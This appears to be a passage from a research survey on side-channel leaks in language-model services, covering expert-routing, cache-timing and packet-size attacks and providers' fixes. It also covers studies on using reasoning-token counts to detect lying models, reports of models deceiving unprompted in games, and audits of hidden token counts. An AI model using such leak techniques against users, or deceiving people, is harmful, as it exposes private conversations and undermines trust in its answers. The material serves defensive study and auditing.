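Nuriyev and Kulp then trained programs to reconstruct the text from the model's choices of experts. They recorded which experts the model used on 100 million tokens of ordinary web text, and tested the programs on 10 million other tokens. A program that processed one token at a time identified 63.1% of them correctly. A second program processed passages of 32 tokens together, so it could use context to resolve doubtful cases, and identified 91.2% correctly. That leaves an average of about three wrong tokens per passage, which a reader could often correct from the rest.

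*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supports this result with a different model, DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 26 layers with 64 experts each and uses six per layer. From a true record of which experts the model used, a simple statistical method recovered 91.5% to 93.6% of the tokens in the model's replies when the training and test data came from the same collection. When they came from different collections, such as medical and financial questions, the figure dropped to between 68% and 86% because the training data contained too few of the specialised words in the test data.

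Nuriyev and Kulp's figures are for an observer who has the complete record for all 24 layers. The observer also needs access to the same model, or a closely related one, to collect training data. They did not test whether a program trained on one model works on another. Their best results are for short passages. When they replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones, the programs recovered less text, but still recovered some.

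Some people could have such a record without using a side channel. An operator might log the expert choices to see whether the work is evenly distributed, or might spread a model over machines owned by several companies, each of which could then see which of its experts were in use. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend that operators protect these records as carefully as the text itself. They also suggest that an observer might infer the experts from a chip's power draw, which a verifier might measure for other reasons, but they did not test this.

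### How much of the record outsiders have obtained

Ding and colleagues tried to obtain the record of which experts the model used from shared hardware. DeepSeek-V2 Lite writes a reply one token at a time, and for each token it fetches the six chosen experts in each layer from memory. Another program on the same machine can sometimes detect which parts of the memory were just used, because those parts respond at a different speed from the rest. The researchers correctly identified 99.2% of the experts when the model ran on a CPU and 94.3% when it ran on a GPU.

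These figures are for a machine with no other users. Accuracy fell when other people's programs ran the same model at the same time.

| Other programs running the model | Graphics chip | Ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| One | 85.1% | 91.2% |
| Two | 78.5% | 83.8% |
| Three | 68.3% | 81.4% |
| Four | 68.4% | 81.8% |

The decline stopped at three because the machine could not run more than three of these programs at once. A larger server might not have such a limit.

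Small errors in the record have a larger effect on the text, because each token involves 156 choices of expert (six in each of 26 layers). At 94.3% accuracy, about nine of those choices are wrong. In the test on the graphics chip, Ding and colleagues recovered 82.5% of the tokens in the replies, compared with 93.6% from the true record. At 68.3% accuracy, about 49 choices would be wrong. For the busy machine, they report how accurately they identified the experts, but not how much text they could reconstruct.

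Prompts are harder to recover than replies because the model processes all their tokens together, so an observer can learn at most how many tokens each expert handled, not which ones. From these counts, Ding and colleagues tried to identify which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health record mentioned. Accuracy was 99.8%, the figure the paper's abstract emphasises, when all the prompts followed a known template. With short prompts in free wording, it was 56.5%, compared with 0.9% expected from guessing, even though the researchers used the true counts instead of measurements. On the same free-wording prompts, accuracy was only 9.5% for TinyMixtral, a small model with four experts per layer.

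The conditions for these measurements were also demanding:

- On the ordinary processor, the observer's program had to run on the same core as the victim's and share a copy of the model software with it.
- On the graphics chip, the two programs again had to share software, and part of the method relied on the chip's built-in performance counters, which an operator can make unavailable to customers.
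- Each model ran on a single device, whereas operators often spread the experts of a large model over many chips.

Commercial services also process tokens from several users in the same pass, which would mix one person's choices with those of others. Ding and colleagues left large distributed systems to future work. They reported their findings to the model-sharing company Hugging Face and to hardware makers including NVIDIA.

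In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) used a different component, a unit for matrix calculations in recent Intel processors. The unit gradually powers down when idle, and the next calculation then takes up to 20,000 processor cycles instead of about 50. A program on the same core can tell whether another program used the unit recently by timing its own calculation on it.

The researchers report identifying the chosen expert with 100% accuracy using this method. But they had built the model for the experiment, with only two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with between 10 and 22. The researchers could tell from the timing which expert had run because one did much more work, and accuracy fell as they made the two more alike.

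| Difference in depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% |
| 6 layers | 96% |
| 4 layers | 82% |
| 3 layers | 69% |
| 2 layers | 46% |

With a difference of two layers, the method did slightly worse than chance. In each model Ding and colleagues tested, all the experts were the same size, so this method would have little to detect. A choice between two experts also conveys at most one bit, while a choice of six out of 64 can convey about 26 bits in every layer. The 100% figure is therefore not comparable with the 94.3% and 99.2% of Ding and colleagues, and it provides almost no evidence about whether text could be recovered.

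The timing of the matrix unit was more informative about models that stop early when they are confident. Kalyanapu and colleagues built a 24-layer model that could skip its last 12 layers, and they could always tell from the timing whether it had. Models tend to be more confident about texts from their training data, so the researchers could also guess with 81% accuracy whether a text had been in that data. The timing revealed something about how the model had processed its input because the designers had made the amount of work depend on the model's confidence. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 the computer maker Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants.

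## What providers changed, and what the fixes cost

Researchers who find a leak usually warn the affected companies before they publish. These warnings have led to several changes since 2024, but most of the fixes only reduce the leak, and each one uses more bandwidth or computing power or slows responses.

### Warnings and responses

In March 2024, Cloudflare announced in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* that researchers at Ben Gurion University had told it about the leak that let Weiss and colleagues reconstruct replies from token lengths. According to *Whisper Leak*, Cloudflare responded by adding a string of random length to each token it streamed. Carlini and Nasr, who published later in 2024, write that every affected service had patched this leak by then. Yet in 2025 McDonald and Bar Or could still recognise a topic from packet sizes alone on OpenAI's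 service. The earlier patch either did not cover the connection they tested or did not hide enough information.

Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about their timing attack in January 2024 and Anthropic in April. Their disclosure statement includes no response from either company. The attack still worked after the token-length patches because filler changes the size of a packet but not its arrival time.

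The warnings about caching had clearer results. In October 2024, Gu and colleagues contacted every provider where they had detected prompt caching and gave them at least 60 days before publication. At least five made changes, but these included updates to documentation as well as an end to sharing between organisations, so fewer than five may have closed the leak. OpenAI fixed its embedding model. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their documented sharing within an organisation, which Gu and colleagues do not count as a vulnerability. The fix at Fireworks appears to have lasted, since Fahey found no sharing between direct accounts there a year later.

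Operators who run open models depend on open serving software, which had the same problem. Pennas and colleagues report that vLLM added an option to separate caches after a public security advisory, CVE-2025-46570. The operator attaches a value called a salt to each request, and only requests with the same salt can share stored results. The option protects users only if their operator turns it on.

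McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. By then four companies had acted:

| Company | Date of fix | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Random-length text in a field called "obfuscation" |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not described |
| Mistral | September 2025 | A field called "p", with a similar effect |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | The same method as OpenAI, for models on Azure |

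Other providers declined, and several never replied. The paper doesn't name them, but its 28 models came from 11 hosts, and the seven missing from the list are Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. The observer scored above 99% on at least one model from DeepSeek and at least one from Groq.

Microsoft tested the Azure fix and concluded that the remaining risk was no longer practical. Microsoft was assessing its own service, and the paper gives before-and-after scores for a deployed fix only for Azure. *NetEcho* reported leaks despite defences in October 2025, but that was so close to the dates in the table that it is weak evidence of whether these particular fixes worked.

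### Filler, groups and dummy packets

Padding adds filler so that a packet's size no longer shows how much text it holds. Sending tokens in groups obscures the size and timing of each token, since an observer sees only one size and one arrival time per group. An operator can also insert dummy packets, which make it harder to tell which sizes and gaps belong to the reply.

McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, and Wei and colleagues tested padding and grouping on their speculative-decoding prototypes. The table shows Wei and colleagues' results for REST, the prototype that leaked most.

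| Study | Fix | Observer's score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whisper Leak* | Random filler | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra traffic |
| *Whisper Leak* | Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in steps |
| *Whisper Leak* | Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Wei and colleagues | Random filler | 100% | 27% | Up to 8.7 times the text data |
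| Wei and colleagues | Groups of 20 passes | 100% | 52% | Longer pauses between updates |
| Wei and colleagues | All packets the same size | 100% | 2% (guessing) | 230 times the text data |

The two studies scored different tasks, so the rows are comparable only within a study. McDonald and Bar Or measured random filler on the live Azure service, but they simulated grouping and dummy packets using existing recordings.

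It is hard to tell from a fall from 97.5% to 92.9% how much safer users are. In the main *Whisper Leak* experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against the same model on Azure with no filler. Its projected precision for a rare topic was 1.5% at 20% recall but 100% at 5% recall, and the 100% figure is based on the small sample of unrelated questions discussed earlier. Microsoft may be right that the remaining leak is impractical to exploit, but the score alone isn't enough to establish that.

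Random filler leaves a signal because it doesn't hide timing, and because random differences tend to average out over a long reply. Making all packets the same size removes the size signal. The 230-fold increase in data is relative to the text alone, which averages between four and five bytes per packet. At Wei and colleagues' fixed size of 1,024 bytes, a reply sent in 300 packets would carry about 307 kilobytes. One user would hardly notice that on a good connection, but a provider would have to send about 307 gigabytes for every million such replies.

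A fix for one leak can leave another open. For example, padding each token to the same length does not hide how many tokens arrive together. Wei and colleagues could still identify more than half of their 50 questions after this kind of padding.

In McDonald and Bar Or's simulation, groups of five removed most of the risk for most models. Grouping worked less well for GPT-4o mini, for reasons they could not explain, and it had not protected the two Alibaba models on the live service. Larger groups hide more, but the text arrives in bursts. At the hypothetical 50 milliseconds per pass used earlier, a service that grouped 20 passes would update the screen once a second.

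Dummy packets cut the size-only score for xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1%, but made no useful difference for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which already sent about 55 tokens at a time.

Microsoft also advises worried users to turn off streaming, use a virtual private network (VPN), or avoid sensitive topics on networks they don't trust. Without streaming, an observer can't see the timing of each piece of the reply but can still see the reply's total size and how long it took. A VPN keeps the local network from seeing which service a person is using, though the traffic still passes through the VPN company on its way to the provider.

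### Separate caches and separate memory

Separate caches stop one customer's request from hitting another's cached prompt, which leaves no timing difference between customers to disguise. Gu and colleagues expected this to lose few cache hits, because different users seldom send prompts with long identical openings. But Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work that found that, in real collections of prompts, up to 30% of requests shared an opening with another user's prompt, and 9% to 60% shared one with the same user's earlier prompts.

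How much performance is lost by separating caches depends on whether users mostly repeat their own prompts or one another's. When Pennas and colleagues simulated users who repeated only their own prompts, separate caches performed as well as a shared one. When the only repetition was in prompt openings shared between users, separate caches produced no hits. Yan and Zhang found that separation raised the median time to first token by 44% to 46% for a 14-billion-parameter model. In a heavier test with an 8-billion-parameter model, separate caches reached their limit at about 14 requests a second. At a load of 24 requests a second, the same hardware completed about 1.6 times as many requests with a shared cache as with separate ones.

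Giving co-tenants separate memory controllers works on the same principle, and it almost eliminated the delay in measurements by Song, Cao and colleagues. This fix adds no filler or waiting, but the cloud company could no longer give a new customer any free chip. It also doesn't address leaks through the network or the prompt cache.

### Two ways to keep a shared cache

Two systems proposed in 2026 try to keep most of the benefit of sharing stored text between users. CacheSolidarity (Pennas and colleagues, March) stops other users from reusing the text once reuse looks suspicious. Mirage (Yan and Zhang, November) still lets them reuse it but removes the speedup.

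CacheSolidarity labels each cached piece of a prompt with the user who created it and flags the piece when another user reuses it. After that, users can reuse cached text beyond the flagged piece only if they stored that text themselves, and the model must recompute the rest. For example, if many users send the same instructions followed by a name, they can all reuse the cached instructions, but someone who tries one name after another to find those other users sent soon stops getting cache hits. The system can also turn this protection off when the server is so busy that cache hits and misses take about the same time.

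Mirage counts how many different continuations a user tries after an opening that the operator has marked as sensitive. In its main configuration, it lets the first reply through at full speed. If more continuations follow in quick succession, it delays their replies long enough to look like cache misses. It delays every token by the same amount, because holding back only the first would release the next few in a burst and reveal the delay. The delay happens at the gateway between the model and the customer, so it doesn't hold up the graphics chip.

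| | CacheSolidarity | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another user reuses a stored piece | One user tries several continuations of a sensitive opening |
| Response | The model recomputes what follows | The gateway delays the reply |
| Cost in ordinary use | Within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing on average | Median first-token time within 1.5% of no defence |
| Cost when triggered | Extra computing and a longer wait | 418 ms to the first token instead of about 150 ms |
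| What stays open | About 4% of sensitive prompts in tests | One undelayed guess, and a small timing difference |

The two systems' overheads can't be compared directly, because neither paper tested the other's system and they used different serving software and workloads. Mirage uses the hardware more efficiently when activity looks suspicious, because it never repeats a calculation just to make a response slower. CacheSolidarity doesn't have to imitate the timing of a cache miss, because blocking reuse causes a real one.

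Both are weakest against a correct first guess. CacheSolidarity flags a piece only after a second user has reused it, so a stranger who guesses correctly on the first try gets a cache hit. Pennas and colleagues estimate that this would expose 1.5% to 5.0% of prompts with private details, depending on the collection. Another 0.01% to 1.35% have the private detail in the first stored piece, which the system cannot protect. They conclude that an operator who needs complete protection must separate the caches.

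Pennas and colleagues also compared their system, CacheSolidarity, with SafeKV, which scans prompts for private information. SafeKV protected about 97% of sensitive prompts, and CacheSolidarity protected 96%. SafeKV missed indirect clues, such as a remark about collecting insulin every week. CacheSolidarity could protect these because it doesn't depend on what the words mean.

### What Mirage's guarantee assumes

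Yan and Zhang call Mirage a "provable" defence. They prove a limit on how much an attacker can learn from timing, provided that three assumptions hold:

- Mirage has marked the opening as sensitive, counts all of the attacker's guesses under it, and has already begun to delay replies.
- Once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more about whether there was a hit.
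- The first-token times of delayed hits and genuine misses differ by no more than a known amount, δ. This is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if a single timing always separates them.

If an attacker wants to recover a secret almost without error, the proof then gives

guesses needed ≥ N + (H − N) / δ

where H is the attacker's uncertainty about the secret in bits and N is the number of guesses that Mirage lets through undelayed. The formula counts each of those as revealing one bit, although a real one can reveal more. For a secret with 20 bits of uncertainty (about a million equally likely possibilities), one undelayed guess and a δ of 0.06, an attacker would need at least 318 guesses.

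The value of δ comes from measurement, so the proof is only as good as the test that produced it. Yan and Zhang trained a detector to tell delayed hits from misses, and its AUC of 0.53 gave them their estimate of 0.06. A better detector might find a larger difference. In fact, one of their other tests reached 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model. The same rough conversion would make δ 0.26 and reduce the minimum to about 74 guesses. (They report an AUC below 0.5 as its mirror image above 0.5, so some of the excess may be noise.)

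In direct tests on the 14-billion-parameter model, one published attack recovered 92.4% of its targets without a defence and 0.2% with Mirage. However, Mirage's guarantee covers only the timing of cache hits, and Yan and Zhang exclude leaks through token counts and shared hardware.

### One pace for every reply

Carlini and Nasr propose a more general defense, in which the service sends one token at a time at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it holds the extra ones for later intervals. They say this would stop their attacks completely.

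The operator has to choose between wasted traffic and delay. In Carlini and Nasr's measurements, sending a message every 10 milliseconds added almost no delay but increased traffic by 50% to 300%. At one message every 80 milliseconds, at least 90% of messages carried real text, so traffic rose by less than 10%. But the services they measured were slow by current standards. A hypothetical service that needs 20 milliseconds per token would take about 24 seconds to deliver a 300-token answer at the 80-millisecond interval, compared with about 6 seconds without a fixed interval.

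Holding output to a constant speed slows it more for users when the model uses speculative decoding. If an operator held the fastest method in Zhou and colleagues' tests to its speed on less predictable text, predictable text would arrive 43% more slowly. The hardware could still finish early and move on to another request, so the operator would keep much of the saving in computing time.

Even if a service sends messages at perfectly regular intervals, an observer can still estimate the length of a reply if the stream stops when the text does. A 40-token refusal ends long before a 300-token answer. To hide this difference, the service would have to keep sending empty messages until a common finishing time. It would also have to make all packets the same size and delay cache hits so that they started no sooner than misses. Together these measures would close most of the channels open to a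 network observer or another customer, but every reply would then look about as slow as the slowest.

Few operators are likely to accept this for ordinary use. They could reserve it for sensitive services, such as a medical one, as long as it covered every conversation there. If users turned it on one conversation at a time, an observer could infer from the steady stream that the conversation was sensitive.

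### What the operator can still record

These defences change only the traffic that leaves the provider's systems. A gateway needs the length of the real text to pad a packet, and the arrival time of the real token to delay a reply. Mirage, for example, records when each piece of text arrives, reads from the serving software how much of the prompt was in the cache, and stores the delay it adds. An operator could log all of this. It also still has the token counts, which it needs for billing.

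With separate caches and controllers, the operator's records no longer include the cache hits and slowdowns that one customer causes for another. The operator can still log how long each request took, how many tokens it used and whether it matched the same customer's earlier prompts. It can therefore protect its users from eavesdroppers and still keep accurate records for an inspector.

The two aims conflict when the inspector doesn't trust the operator. If a provider delays its cache hits, as Mirage does for suspicious requests, an outside audit like that of Gu and colleagues may find nothing, and the inspector has to rely on the provider's own logs. Constant streams of equal-sized packets would create the same difficulty for anyone monitoring a data centre's network traffic. Direct access to the serving system would restore the evidence, but it would require the provider's cooperation.

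Detailed logs are also a privacy risk. Nuriyev and Kulp showed that a record of which experts a model used can reveal nearly all of the text, so an operator who keeps such a record for inspectors is in effect keeping the conversations. Token counts and total times reveal much less and may be enough for many checks.

The count of cached tokens in usage records helps customers check their bills, but it can also expose the prompts of people who share an account. Mirage's delays wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker could read the cache hit directly from the record. The provider could withhold the count, which would make bills harder to check, or give each person a separate cache and report the full count.

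## Reasoning-token counts as a sign of untruthful answers

Providers that hide a model's reasoning often still report its length in tokens. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) asked whether this count could help detect untruthful answers. They took the idea from psychology, where response-time studies suggest that people answer more slowly when they lie. All three models they tested wrote more reasoning when told to lie than when told to be truthful, but the instruction itself may explain much of the difference.

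### Why count the tokens instead of reading them

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that it is being dishonest, because the reasoning, even when the provider shows it, may be a poor guide to why the model gave its answer. Researchers often test whether reasoning is faithful by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work showing that models often leave out what influenced them, and a theoretical argument that faithful reasoning is hard to achieve and to verify.

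An omission isn't necessarily misleading, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) had models reason about the same question many times. With 16 attempts, one small Gemma model acknowledged a hint attributed to a professor at least once in close to 90% of cases, so its single attempts had often just been incomplete. The other two models stayed below 50%, and the extra attempts hardly helped with two other kinds of hint.

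The main attraction of a token count is that nobody has to interpret it. But it can help detect untruthful answers only if the length of the reasoning depends on whether the answer is honest. Morales and colleagues cite two findings from 2025 that make this link plausible, one about human response times and one about reasoning that omits information.

### Token counts and human response times

The problems that take people longest also need the most processing from reasoning models, according to a study by de Varda and colleagues that MIT News reported in November 2025. The study compared people's response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the same problems. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the correlation as 0.97 across the averages for seven kinds of task, and 0.57 on average among problems of the same kind. The higher figure shows little more than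 that the same kinds of task are slow for both people and the model. The lower figure is closer to what a lie detector would need. At that correlation, reasoning length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) doubt that the extra tokens reflect extra effort. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed it. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much for single-digit sums as for double-digit ones, although people took longer on the double-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models have learned to write more about the kinds of problem that had longer worked solutions in their training data.

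Hu and Wang answered with a test of two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings. The correlation with human times was similar at every setting, which they take as a sign that it is a stable result of training. But the setting hardly changed the number of tokens on most tasks, and Hu and Wang say that a stable correlation would be uninformative in that case. Their arithmetic results are better evidence. The harder version of a problem got more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, though these are really 16 comparisons repeated at three similar settings.

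Newer results are mixed on whether reasoning-token counts track human effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation in problems that ask for the most likely explanation of some facts, even after controlling for problem length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 questions about invented words and found no general match, although OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more about the ones that took people longer. Token counts seem to be a rough measure of difficulty on some tasks, which makes them harder to use for lie detection, because an honest answer to a hard question may take as many tokens as a lie about an easy one.

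According to Morales and colleagues, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) observed that models wrote more when their reasoning was unfaithful, meaning that it left out information that had influenced the answer. But unfaithful reasoning doesn't always come with an untruthful answer, because a model can follow a hint without mentioning it and still answer correctly.

In contrast, an earlier hackathon report from 2024, which Morales and colleagues cite, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote fewer tokens when it was being deceptive. That model doesn't reason before answering, so the report's counts include only answer tokens.

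### Truth-tellers, liars and bullshitters

Morales and colleagues wrote 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some asked the model to apply a stated rule to a case, some asked about facts, such as how most people define fraud, and some asked what a person ought to do. Each model answered every question in three assigned roles: a truth-teller, a liar who always says what is false, and a "bullshitter" who speaks without regard for whether something is true. In all three roles the model had to think step by step and then answer with a single letter, so almost all the variation in response length came from the reasoning.

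Morales and colleagues ran two small models, Google's Gemma-4-e4b and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9b, on their own machines and used OpenAI's larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, through a hosting company. They ran the full set of questions many times on each model and analysed between 6,930 and 12,600 responses per model. The models chose the right answer at least 99.9% of the time in the truth-teller role and a wrong one 96% to 98% of the time in the liar role. The researchers excluded the few answers that didn't fit the assigned role.

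| Model | Truths compared with lies | Truths compared with indifferent answers | Indifferent answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% fewer tokens | 9.4% fewer | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 41.2% |

In other words, lies took about 1.1 times as many reasoning tokens as truths in Gemma, twice as many in GPT-OSS and three times as many in Qwen. (These are ratios of geometric means, which keep a few very long responses from dominating the average.)

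The figure for Gemma understates the difference because it covers only the responses in which the model reasoned. Gemma skipped reasoning in 28.4% of responses as a truth-teller, compared with 5.8% as a liar. When Gemma had to apply a rule, its reasoning was 22.7% longer for lies than for truths, but on questions of fact it was only about 1.6% longer, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-OSS's reasoning was about half as long for truths as for lies on every kind of question.

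Indifferent answers were about as long as lies in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and longer than lies in Qwen. Morales and colleagues had expected indifferent answers to be the shortest, since a speaker who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to work it out.

### What the extra tokens were for

The indifferent answers offer a rough test of whether falsehood itself makes the reasoning longer. Suppose the length depended only on whether the final answer was right or wrong. A mixture of right and wrong answers should then fall between the truths and the lies, and because the figures are geometric means,

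expected length relative to truths = (length of lies relative to truths)^(share of wrong answers)

About 24% of GPT-OSS's indifferent answers were wrong, so they should have been 2.04^0.239 ≈ 1.2 times as long as its truths.

| Model | Lies | Indifferent answers, expected | Indifferent answers, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen | 3.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

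Gemma gave wrong answers nearly 90% of the time in this role, so its result is inconclusive. In the other two models, the indifferent answers were far longer than their mix of right and wrong answers would explain. The role a model played evidently affected the token count even when its answer was true.

The reasoning texts suggest several causes for the gap in token counts. When told to lie, the models often found the right answer first, ruled it out and then chose among the other three, sometimes ranking them by how convincing they sounded. Only the choice among wrong answers looks like an attempt to deceive. A model telling the truth has no such choice to make once it has found the answer, so part of the gap may come from the multiple-choice format. The models also spent tokens working out what a liar or bullshitter would do and checking that their choice fit the role. Qwen's reasoning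 sometimes raised the possibility that the instruction was a test of its safety training. The prompt for the indifferent role also contained contradictory instructions to think carefully and to have no regard for the truth.

A useful control would be a truthful task with an awkward extra step, such as finding the correct answer and then giving the next letter of the alphabet. If that task produced as many tokens as lying, a high token count would indicate complicated instructions rather than lying. Morales and colleagues say they can't rule out that the extra tokens come from the effort of understanding the role, and that their examples from the reasoning are anecdotal.

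It is also unclear what would count as a lie on questions about what people ought to do, since the right answer is a matter of opinion. The researchers suggest measuring the model's usual answer before assigning any role and treating that answer as its sincere one.

### From averages to single answers

A user deciding whether to believe an answer has one token count and nothing to compare it with. Morales and colleagues had each model answer the same questions in all three roles, and their statistical analysis accounted for the typical token count of each question. They compared groups of answers and did not test how often a count would correctly identify a single lie.

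How well it could do so depends on how much the counts vary for other reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ for truths and lies, and that lies are typically R times as long. Then

AUC = Φ[ln R / (σ√2)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With an invented σ of 0.5, about two thirds of the counts would be within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one. The AUC would be 0.56 for Gemma, 0.84 for GPT-OSS and 0.95 for Qwen. With a σ of 1, which might be more realistic for a mixture of easy and hard questions, these figures would fall to 0.53, 0.69 and 0.79. The real counts don't follow neat bell curves (Qwen's had two peaks), so this only shows how quickly a large average difference can shrink into a weak test. Even a good AUC would leave most flags wrong if lies were rare, as with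 the rare topics in encrypted traffic.

Ordinary settings can change reasoning-token counts by a similar amount. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), raising the effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from high to extra high on a set of difficult science questions increased the reasoning share of the cost of generated tokens from 76.7% to 85.5%, or from about 3.3 to 5.9 reasoning tokens per answer token. If the answers stayed the same length, the model wrote 1.8 times as much reasoning, which is close to the gap between truths and lies in GPT-OSS. An observer would therefore need to know the effort setting to interpret the count.

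The signal may also be visible, with more noise, to someone who can only time the replies. In the data of Morales and colleagues, response time had a rank correlation with reasoning tokens of 0.97 or more for the two models the researchers ran on their own machines, and 0.78 for GPT-OSS over the internet.

### When reasoning makes a model more honest

Long reasoning can also accompany honest answers. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models recommended the honest or the deceptive option, either at once or after reasoning for a set number of sentences, from 1 to 64. They favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once. They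 were more honest when they had to reason first, and their honesty generally increased with the number of sentences.

This doesn't contradict Morales and colleagues, who fixed the honesty of the answer and measured the length. Yuan and colleagues fixed the length and measured the honesty. Both results could hold if models lean towards honesty by default and need extra reasoning to follow an order to lie, which is one of the explanations Morales and colleagues consider. But an observer who treated long reasoning as suspicious would be wrong about many of the cases Yuan and colleagues studied, where a model thought for longer and chose honesty as a result. (Their models were also recommending that a user deceive someone, which is different from lying to the user.)

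Yuan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could predict the recommendation of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from its reasoning, cut off before any sentence that revealed the decision. Gemini predicted correctly for about 97% of the texts that led to an honest recommendation but only about 53% of those that led to a deceptive one, which the researchers describe as no better than chance. They note that many of the texts read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

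The two figures are less discouraging when taken together. Gemini called only about 3% of the honest texts deceptive, while random guessing would have mislabeled half of them. Since the sample was half honest and half deceptive, about 95% of Gemini's predictions of deception would have been correct (53 out of every 56). But it missed nearly half of the deceptive recommendations. A token count would be most useful for those, but nobody appears to have tested whether the reasoning behind them was unusually long.

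The same experiments suggest another test that doesn't depend on reading the reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues reworded a dilemma or had the model answer again, deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. A user could therefore ask the same question several times in different words and distrust answers that change. This takes several times as much compute as asking once, and it might not work on a model with firm instructions to lie, which could give the same false answer every time.

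### Lies that nobody ordered

The closest study to a replication is Taylor and Bergen's *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), in which 18 models played simple games for points. In the main game, the model secretly chose A or B and then sent a message to the other player, who chose next. The two players' interests were opposed, so the model could gain by misstating its choice. The instructions didn't tell it to, but every model did so in some conditions.

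Four of the 18 were reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B, which Morales and colleagues also tested. All four wrote significantly more words of reasoning before a message that misstated their choice. Taylor and Bergen also counted words such as "mislead" and "trick", adjusting for the length of the text, but the results were mixed, so length was a more consistent sign of deception than vocabulary.

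This result removes the objection that the experimenter had cast the model as a liar. But Taylor and Bergen chose this analysis after the planned ones and, like Morales and colleagues, compared groups without giving a detection rate. Also, only some of the games offered a reason to deceive, and in one, every outcome was worth zero points, which leaves little to think about. If the comparison mixed games, the extra words may partly reflect harder decisions. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models may have written more because their training in honesty conflicted with their training in reasoning, but they did not test this.

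No one appears to have published token counts or response times for models that deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Morales and colleagues list it among the behaviours that still need testing. A model that worked out the right answer and then chose a wrong one would probably write more than usual, as the lying models did, while one that didn't try might write less.

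### Checking a count that the provider supplies

All of this assumes that the provider reports the count accurately. Researchers have studied the accuracy of these counts mainly as a billing problem, because hidden reasoning makes up most of what customers pay for. In the runs that *The Reasoning Tax* analysed, its median share of the cost of generated tokens was 94.7%.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that checks the length of the reasoning without revealing most of it. The provider divides the hidden text into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses a model the auditor has chosen to compute an embedding for each token and each block, then combines each token's embedding with its block's to make a fingerprint for that token. It hashes each fingerprint into a short code that changes completely if the fingerprint changes at all. It then hashes these codes in pairs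 and repeats this with the results until one code is left, which it sends to the auditor.

That final code commits the provider to the whole text. The auditor can then ask for a few fingerprints, along with the neighbouring codes needed to recompute the final one. For a text of 4,096 tokens, checking one token takes only 12 neighbouring codes, because each step halves the number of codes. If the provider had changed the token after committing, the recomputed code would not match the original.

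This stops a provider from reporting more tokens than the reasoning contains, but the provider can still add worthless text to the reasoning before committing to it. CoIn therefore also checks whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If a sample fails, the auditor examines more blocks and flags the provider only if none leads to a pass.

CoIn performed best when the provider had added three invented tokens for every genuine one, detecting the forgery 94.7% of the time on average. (The cost share above is the same figure by coincidence.) When only 10% of the tokens were forged, it detected the forgery 40.1% of the time. Honest reasoning can also look irrelevant, for example when the model tries an approach and abandons it. The check of blocks against answers wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks. A provider that wrongly failed a whole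 audit would have to reveal its hidden reasoning to clear itself, and the method doesn't work without the provider's cooperation.

A different approach is to predict how much reasoning an answer should have needed. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model, PALACE, to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the question and the visible answer. A reported count far above the estimate is suspicious. The table shows the results for a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

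| Subject | Estimates within 33% of the true count | Error in the total over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 6.7% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 16.7% |
| Programming | 58.4% | 7.8% |

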